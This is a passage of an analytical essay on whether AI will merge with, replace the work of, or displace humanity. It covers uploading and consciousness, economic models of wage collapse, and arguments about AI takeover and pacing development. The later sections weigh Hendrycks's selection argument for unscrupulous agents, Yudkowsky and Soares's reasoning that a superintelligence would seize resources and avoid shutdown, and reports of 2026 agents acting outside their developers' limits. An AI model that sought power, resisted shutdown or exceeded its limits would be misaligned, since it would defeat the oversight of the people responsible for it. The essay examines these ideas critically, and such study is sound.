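A copy could be conscious and still not be Anna, just as an identical twin is conscious but a different person. On the bodily view, Anna could also survive without being conscious, as a patient in a coma does. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore list having the same kind of experiences and being the same person as separate goals for an emulation.

Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue that a silicon brain would be conscious if its parts did everything that neurons do. Suppose that such a brain had no qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. If a man's neurons were replaced with chips one by one while he watched a basketball game, his experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade. It's hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could make it vanish. If it faded, then halfway through he would see dull pink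 while sincerely describing bright red uniforms, because his chips would produce the same words and judgements as his neurons would have. He would reason perfectly well but be badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience wouldn't fade.

John Searle described the same operation with a bleaker ending. The patient realises that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Searle held that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, so a computer model of a brain would no more think than a computer model of a stomach would digest a pizza. But if the chips do exactly what the neurons did, nothing in the patient's head has changed in a way that could make him think he is going blind, so a defender of Searle's view has to say that he goes blind without noticing.

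That is less absurd than it sounds. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, a condition called Anton syndrome. But the damage also affects their judgement, while the man at the basketball game thinks as clearly as ever.

A better biological reply, from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, is that the replacement chips may be impossible. Besides passing signals, neurons take in fuel, clear away waste and respond to chemicals drifting past, and these activities affect when they fire. A device that matched all of this might have to be another living cell. If so, Chalmers's argument fails because it depends on those chips, but that wouldn't rule out conscious silicon.

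Even if the chips worked, uploading would require another step: running the mind as a program on an ordinary computer. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system's parts physically affect each other. On his theory, chips wired together like neurons could be conscious, but an ordinary computer running a program that describes those chips would have almost no consciousness. Anna might therefore stay conscious through years of surgery but lose consciousness when she was moved to a data centre, even though the program would still report that the move had gone well.

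### Merging, or replacement by a copy

Neuron-by-neuron replacement is the only one of the four procedures that would merge Anna with a machine, because her neurons and the devices would work as one thinker for years. On the psychological view, she survives the procedure, and uploading completes the merger. On the bodily view, she has merged with the machine halfway through, but the merger gradually turns into replacement.

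If psychological continuity is enough for survival, destructive scanning turns Anna into a machine without any period of merging, and she gets what advocates of merging want. On the bodily view, and on Schneider's, she dies and a copy replaces her. A copy made while she is alive could be a colleague or a rival, but it wouldn't help Anna herself keep up with AI. A replica built from records replaces her on every view in the table, unless a good likeness counts as survival.

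On Parfit's view, whether Anna merges with a machine or is replaced by one matters less than how much of her psychology continues. This is a problem for people who want to upload to keep pace with AI, because Anna could survive the scan by Parfit's standard and still lose most of that continuity within a year. Andregg hopes that uploads will run faster than real time and that people will be able to edit them. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. By then it might remember as little of Anna's life as she remembers of being two, and every edit to make it cleverer could weaken the connection further.

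## Whether machines would replace human workers

Even if machines surpassed people at most tasks, employers might still hire people for those tasks. Economists who expect this usually cite comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. The principle depends on what each side gives up by doing one job instead of another.

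### Keeping a job that a machine does better

Suppose that in an hour, a computer running an AI system can write 100 market reports or prepare 20 sets of accounts, while a bookkeeper can write one report or prepare two sets of accounts. The machine is faster at both, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to prepare a set of accounts, while she could write only half a report in the time she takes. If a report sells for $10, an hour of machine time is worth $1,000, so each set of accounts the machine prepares costs $50 in lost report sales. The bookkeeper prepares two sets an hour, so she can charge up to $100 an hour before the machine becomes cheaper.

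*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, discusses a common comparison of people living alongside AGI to ants living alongside people. Even if the comparison holds, useful exchange between people and AGI might still be possible, because an AGI that does one thing gives up the chance to do another. A person would then have work only because the AGI had something more valuable to do.

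If companies build many more machines, an hour of machine time gets cheaper. Let *p* be its price, *h* the amount of work a person does in an hour and *m* the amount a machine does. The highest wage an employer will pay is then:

$$w = p \times \frac{h}{m}$$

The bookkeeper works a tenth as fast as the machine, so her wage can be at most a tenth of the price of machine time:

| Price of an hour of machine time | Bookkeeper's highest hourly wage |
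|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 |
| $200 | $20 |
| $80 | $8 |
| $10 | $1 |

If she needs $8 an hour to live on, her wages no longer cover that once machine time costs less than $80 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is some job she is relatively good at, but not that the job pays enough to live on.

The table holds other prices fixed. Machines that could do a bookkeeper's work for less money would probably also make food and clothing cheaper, so a wage of $1 might buy more than it does now. But land and energy may not become cheaper, because their supply is harder to increase and data centres compete with households for both.

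### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that people could lose their place in production as horses did when farmers bought tractors. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark later observed that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

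People have several advantages over horses. They can retrain, which helps as long as there is new work that machines do worse, but helps much less if an AI system can learn that work just as quickly. People also vote and own property. A former bookkeeper with shares in the companies that own the machines could live comfortably without a job. But many people own very little, and those who lose their economic role may lose political influence too.

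Another objection is that machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries while wages have risen. This is good evidence about partial automation, but demand for horses also rose while machines could do only part of their work. The number of horses in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900 as railways spread, because horses were still needed to haul goods to and from the stations. Demand collapsed when engines could do that hauling too.

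### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn this pattern into a model. They divide all work into very small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Each year machines can do slightly harder ones. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings) and *L* the number of workers. Labour stops being scarce when:

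$$\frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi} = \frac{K}{L}$$

With ten units of capital per worker, workers earn more than machines until machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%. Before then, people do only the tasks that machines can't. Afterwards, there are too few of those tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do work that machines can also do, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

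Wages start to fall before that point. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, they rise until machines can do about 83% of the tasks, then fall by about 85% before automation reaches 91%. Wages could therefore rise while a country automates four-fifths of its work, leading people to conclude wrongly that they would keep rising as the rest was automated.

Investment pushes in the other direction, since more machinery makes workers relatively scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

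| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
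| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

These scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and their periods of 20 and 5 years come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. But in the model, full automation makes wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. Output then grows by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario, so the country becomes very rich while wages stagnate.

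The business-as-usual result is also fragile. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

### Work that growth depends on

In *We Won't Be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) asks which work people would keep in the long run if AI, given enough computing power, could do all of it. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, growing food, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays the same. Hospitality, crafts, design and customer support may be supplementary.

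Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose machines built power stations and only people inspected them. As computing power grew, machines could build ever more stations, but the fixed number of inspectors would limit how many could open until machines did inspections too. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. In Restrepo's model, machines are like a very large country trading with a small one. The large country may produce both goods, and its own costs then set the price.

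A worker whose job machines also do then earns:

$$W = A \times c$$

Here *c* is the computing power needed to do the worker's job, and *A* is the output that one unit of computing power can produce. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable. The same reasoning applied to the bookkeeper's wage, but Restrepo measures wages in goods instead of dollars, which already accounts for falling prices.

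Wages therefore stay above zero, but they stop growing while output continues to grow with computing power. Restrepo estimates the world's present computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and a human brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. If 5 billion workers each count for 10<sup>16</sup>, they total 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Once machines have a hundred times that capacity, workers receive at most about 1% of all income. Computing capacity would have to double about 22 times to reach that level.

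Restrepo also argues that workers as a group wouldn't earn less than they did before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But his proof starts from an economy in which computers do no work, so it doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this, since full automation returns wages to their level before any automation. Restrepo's argument also applies only to workers' total earnings, so some groups could still lose badly.

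The argument can fail altogether if the AI-free zone needs land or minerals for which the AI economy will pay more. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. A worker who rents her home might receive little of the income from land.

How quickly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually as people move to other tasks. If the limit is software, a breakthrough could automate the last task left in a trade, and pay in that trade would drop immediately.

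### What might keep human work valuable

As long as people must do part of a job that machines otherwise perform, they can earn more than ever, because each hour of their work makes a large amount of machine work useful. Restrepo expects these wage premiums to be large but temporary. They last only until machines can do the remaining part, and the job may need far fewer people even before then.

Physical work has some protection for now because robots are still poor at it, and none can reliably do a plumber's job. But if one could, the cost of hardware may not protect plumbers for long. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts 20,000 working hours, or $5 an hour before repairs and electricity. Even if it worked half as fast as a plumber, it would hold the plumber's wage down to about $10 an hour. Plumbers would also face competition from retrained office workers if AI automated office work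 first.

The law can keep wages above what a machine would cost by forbidding the use of machines for certain work. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may reserve the work of judges, priests and lawmakers for people. Requiring only that a person be legally responsible for the work protects fewer jobs than it might seem to, because one engineer may be allowed to sign off the work of 50 machines.

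A preference for human service could protect far more jobs. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services from other people, workers would receive a fifth of all income, however rich the economy became. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

Restrepo disagrees because he assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing "human touch". He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. They probably wouldn't, but a patient mostly wants to get well. People go to concerts although recordings cost almost nothing, and they watch human chess champions who would lose to a phone app. Here the person is part of what customers pay for, so a better machine isn't a substitute. How much of their income people would spend this way is probably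 the most important unknown in the argument.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already replacing workers concerns young people in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

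Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

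Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, as we would expect if AI were the cause.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call descriptive, not causal. When they compare only the most and least exposed groups, the gap is about 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may have had other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, though AI may also be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the same gap was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data.

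In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer a different explanation for the fall in junior hiring: remote work makes beginners harder to train and supervise. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

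The two are hard to separate because they affect largely the same jobs, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in young people's share of new hires. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk. The disagreement probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

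The timing doesn't fully fit either explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. AI can't have started that decline, but it could help explain why the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026. The newsletter also suggests that remote work split junior jobs into digital tasks that AI could later take over. If so, both explanations would be partly right.

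Other studies mostly favour the sceptics:

- Employ America notes that recent graduates' unemployment was already getting worse relative to other workers' for years before firms widely used generative AI.
- The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people without degrees too, although they are much less likely to work in exposed jobs.
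- Temple University (2026) describes a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask that found no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations.
- NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a study of more than 21,000 US firms. Entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption at the firms that invested most in AI.

The last result is weaker than it looks, because firms that are already growing can afford both more AI and more staff. Overall, AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

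The latest US figures show weak hiring but not mass replacement of workers by machines. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. Yet unemployment had fallen to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier, employers had 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October, and new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest in more than 57 years. If machines were displacing workers on a large scale, employers would be unlikely to have so many vacancies and lay off so few people.

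Part of the fall in unemployment came from a smaller workforce. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the workforce shrank by about 1.04 million in a year, possibly because of retirements and tighter immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Employment in finance may be worth watching because the industry has many office jobs exposed to AI. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that finance employment was 129,000 below its May 2025 peak, though higher interest rates could also explain that.

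### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that an economic singularity was approaching. He defined it as a point after which computers and software would replace other inputs so easily that growth would keep accelerating. As an economy approached that point, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital.

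Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, wasn't accelerating. Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that he thought it would take about a century to reach the level his model required. He also found that when technology made products cheaper, people tended to spend a smaller share of their income on them, which limits how much one fast-improving industry can speed up the whole economy.

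Nordhaus's data predate the spread of large language models. Heavy investment in AI since then should have improved the result of his test based on computers' share of capital. Wage growth has still not accelerated. Average hourly pay in the United States rose by 3% in the year to November 2026, before adjusting for inflation. But wage growth is an awkward test of whether machines are replacing workers, because Nordhaus expected wages to soar near a singularity, while Korinek and Suh expect them to collapse.

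### Telling a passing shift from lasting replacement

Workers lose jobs to machines in both cases, so job losses alone can't tell them apart. These signs would be more informative:

| Sign | Passing shift between jobs | Lasting replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their jobs | Most find similar pay within a few years | Many stay out of work or settle for much less |
| Pay in jobs that AI can't do | Holds steady or rises | Falls as displaced workers compete for them |
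| Workers' share of national income | Recovers after a dip | Keeps falling while output grows |
| New kinds of work | Employers hire people to do it | Machines do most of it from the start |

Even these signs could be misleading for years. In Korinek and Suh's bout-of-automation scenario, wages collapse much as they do in the aggressive AGI scenario, and recover only after about nine years. What happens to new work should show sooner which scenario is under way, because wages can recover only if enough tasks remain that only people can do.

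Following the young Americans in the payroll data as they age will provide a slower test. Someone who was 22 in 2023 will turn 30 in 2031. If those who missed out on jobs exposed to AI have found careers at similar pay by then, AI or remote work will have delayed their careers or moved them into other work. If they are still behind, and employers have also stopped hiring 30-year-olds for those jobs, replacement will be the better explanation.

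## Whether machines would replace humanity

Even if machines did nearly all paid work, people could still own them, write the laws and live well. Some researchers expect a much worse outcome, in which people lose control over the future or die out. They describe three ways this could happen. Competition could favour AI systems whose spread harms people, a superintelligence could seize control, or institutions that no longer need people could stop serving them. These arguments have different premises, so someone can reject one and still worry about the others.

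### Evolutionary competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argues from two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, in the sense that they behave in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is ready to mate with him sooner.

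Selection doesn't require DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three, since companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

Hendrycks imagines that most companies tell their agents "don't break the law", while a few say "don't get caught breaking the law". The second kind of agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Suppose these agents start as 1% of the total and spread 5% faster in every generation. After *n* generations, the ratio of unscrupulous agents to law-abiding ones is:

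$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.05^{n}$$

They become the majority after about 95 generations. That would take humans more than two thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could eventually pass in a few minutes.

The same calculation shows the argument's weakest point. If fines and lost customers made the unscrupulous agents spread 5% more slowly, they would nearly vanish. Which agents spread depends on what buyers, courts and regulators reward. People turned wolves into dogs in a similar way, by keeping the tame ones. Hendrycks answers that an AI system may also spread by merely appearing useful, and that companies will check less as the systems improve. But he accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition, and suggests designing AI's motives carefully, restricting its actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

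His definition of selfishness also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish. So do AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). People could govern a world full of AI that is selfish in this sense, and would lose control only if they also lost the power to change which systems succeed.

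### Seizure of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a much more sudden end. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", in a passage quoted by Lawfare. The argument goes roughly like this:

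1. Someone will build a superintelligence using methods like today's.
2. These methods don't let developers choose what it will aim for.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, and if nobody can switch the system off.
4. A superintelligence could overcome human resistance.

It would then take the resources it wanted, and people would die even if it had nothing against them.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise by arguing that AI is "grown, not crafted", because nobody directly programs a model's aims. They compare training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. The third premise is known as instrumental convergence. For example, a system built only to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers and none if someone turned it off, so it would have reason to acquire computers and avoid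 shutdown.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set. This is good evidence that developers can't yet reliably control what capable agents do, which gives the second premise some support. The agents' behavior doesn't show that they had lasting aims of their own or could have stopped people from shutting them down.

Instrumental convergence is more plausible as a tendency than as a rule. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that controlling resources might help a system achieve another objective, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention. For example, a system might have an aim that it can complete within a few days, or one that includes obeying its operators. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence keep such an aim. That may be true, but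 it depends on the present state of engineering, which could change.

The fourth premise has drawn more criticism. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* treats gaining power over the physical world as a separate step that needs its own defence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to steer the world towards a chosen outcome, a superintelligence succeeds by definition, and the question is whether anyone will build one. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on parables, analogies and a long story about a fictional AI called Sable instead of evidence. Direct evidence about a machine that doesn't exist is hard to get, which is a reason for less confidence than the book's title expresses.

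Killing everyone is also harder than defeating everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and that some might adapt even after a severe disaster. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene, survive and recover would all fail. Published probabilities vary widely, as Torres (2025) shows in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Toby Ord estimated about a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, a category that includes more than extinction. Yudkowsky put the chance of annihilation above 95%. Both numbers are personal judgements, not measurements.

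### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of the future even if no machine tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly make things that people want and have earned the money to buy.

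If AI does the work, people lose much of that influence. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their growing wealth to shape law and public opinion, which helps them grow further. People who expect machines to take over a skill stop learning it, so the machines become harder to do without. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't.

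Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. Suppose all income goes to people today, and their income then doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. People would be disempowered in the relative sense, because their share of income would have fallen to 2% and most of the economy would serve other purposes. Their disempowerment would become absolute if AI operations outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live.

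*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress and not explaining how it would cause humans to lose power. The assumption about institutions is also open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. But the state still needs workers, who expect to be pensioners one day. Among oil producers, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies rely on oil revenue and give their citizens little say in government. Strong institutions can apparently survive when the state no longer depends on its citizens' work, but people probably need to build them before that happens.

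In its weaker form, this argument is the most plausible of the three, because it needs neither superintelligence nor hostile machines. The conclusion that the loss would be permanent is much less certain. People would have years to notice what was happening, although Kulveit and colleagues think AI's growing influence over politics and culture would make it hard to respond together. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss.

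### Whether the abler kind rules

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI, or people augmented with it, will inevitably succeed humanity. His reasons, given in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, are that no organisation acts for humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

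Sutton's last reason doesn't describe human politics well. The cleverest people rarely govern, and the physicists who designed the atomic bomb didn't decide where to drop it. It fits relations between species better, since chimpanzees live wherever humans let them. But people currently design AI, own it and make laws that it has to obey, and chimpanzees never had any of these advantages over humans.

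Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability as only one of several properties an AI system would need to take over. It would also need freedom to act without approval, access to things outside its computer, and the ability to keep operating. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power. However, companies are giving AI agents more access because it makes the agents more useful.

Designed motives and human ownership could each prevent machines from ruling, but every route to displacement offers a way around them:

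| Route | How designed motives could fail | How ownership and law could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary competition | Less scrupulous systems win customers | Developers move to countries with weaker rules |
| Seizure of control | Training produces aims that nobody chose | The system evades or overpowers the people enforcing the law |
| Gradual disempowerment | Systems obey owners whose interests differ from most people's | Owners use their wealth to change the law |

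So greater ability doesn't guarantee that machines would rule, but it makes these protections harder to maintain. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap between what AI systems can do, *C*<sub>AI</sub>, and people's capacity to monitor and restrain them, *C*<sub>control</sub>:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than people's control. The two have no common scale, and a widening gap may still leave a comfortable margin of safety. The formula mainly shows that people can reduce the danger by improving control as well as by slowing AI.

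### Whether machine successors would be welcome

Some people think a world run by machines could be better than ours. Moravec described the machines as humanity's children, and Sutton suggests that people could choose to think of AI in the same way and be proud of it. Torres quotes a report that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The next step in evolution isn't necessarily a better one, so this view needs an argument about value.

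Derek Shiller supplied one in his 2017 article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It can be set out in three steps:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. People will probably be able to create artificial beings whose lives go much better than human lives.
3. The planet's resources would do more good if they supported these beings instead of humans.

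Shiller concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction. This wouldn't have to involve killing anyone, because people could stop having children.

The second step requires conscious machines. If a machine feels nothing, its life can't go well or badly for it, and replacing people with such machines would leave none of what Shiller wants more of. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) says that today's AI is "dark inside". She once asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could be superhuman merely because it solves problems faster. Her question is a good answer to anyone who infers from test scores that AI deserves to replace humanity. But it concerns present systems and doesn't show that machines could never be conscious.

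Klainerman goes further, doubting that consciousness will appear just because a system becomes complex enough. He compares unexplained appeals to "emergence" to invoking the hand of God. As with uploads, there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Without one, Shiller's plan is a terrible gamble, because human extinction would be irreversible and people could instead delay creating successors until they know more.

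Shiller's case would be much stronger if the machines were conscious and very happy. An opponent would then need to argue that humanity matters for its own sake, and not just for the good experiences people have. Nicholas Agar defends something close to this in *Humanity's End* (2010). He argues that what is valuable for members of one species may not be valuable for members of another, so people can reasonably prefer a human life to a posthuman one that contains more of what posthumans enjoy. Most parents wouldn't exchange their child for a happier one, and few people would think that irrational. Shiller's defenders can reply that favouring one's own species is a prejudice. That charge is powerful against people who are cruel to other conscious beings, but much weaker against people who only want their own kind to continue.

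Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved, so it would not be bad if it happened because everyone freely decided not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity would itself also be bad, for instance because it would prevent future happiness or end art and science. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

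A person who says "we must prevent human extinction" may count machines that replace our species as human. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence that killed every member of our species. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Torres warns that people who use such definitions can seem to agree with someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive, even while they work to replace it.

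Torres applies this worry to merging. An uploaded mind would have no body, would never age, and could share memories with other minds until the boundaries between them blurred. Torres concludes that uploading would replace the human condition instead of improving it, and that probably only the rich would get the chance. Someone who cares mainly about personal survival, and believes that an upload would preserve it, may accept the end of *Homo sapiens* in exchange, but anyone who cares about humanity for its own sake has good reason to refuse.

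Even people who want radical change can care about the difference between transforming humans and replacing them. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* describes an interview in which Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure. Thiel hesitated, then discussed uploading, so he seems more interested in people becoming digital than in a separate AI species taking over.

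### Whether people can decline

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can slow down when they want to. By August, OpenAI had paused some of its training, though no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation that month to a caution flag in a motor race. In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough.

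A pause of several weeks is very different from deciding never to build superintelligence. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the main obstacle, the intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, which is probably why so many people whose companies are racing could agree to it.

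Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company was ahead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported the related criticism that a slowdown could entrench the largest companies just as others are trying to catch up.

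Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answered part of this in November by proposing principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access that employees have.
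- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement by setting a minimum time between generations of AI. But Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and argues that its race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

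Any limit also needs something to measure. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token. Companies would agree not to pass a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. Pachocki concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could keep advancing while staying within the limit. He didn't name a first threshold, and the companies had made no binding deal by late November.

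Governments have been slower to commit. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet leading models before wide release, which could delay their release but wouldn't stop companies from training them. China was hostile at first and called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The fear that China would overtake a slower America may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate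 it. These estimates weaken the case for the United States to race China, but they don't show that it could stop for decades while China continued.

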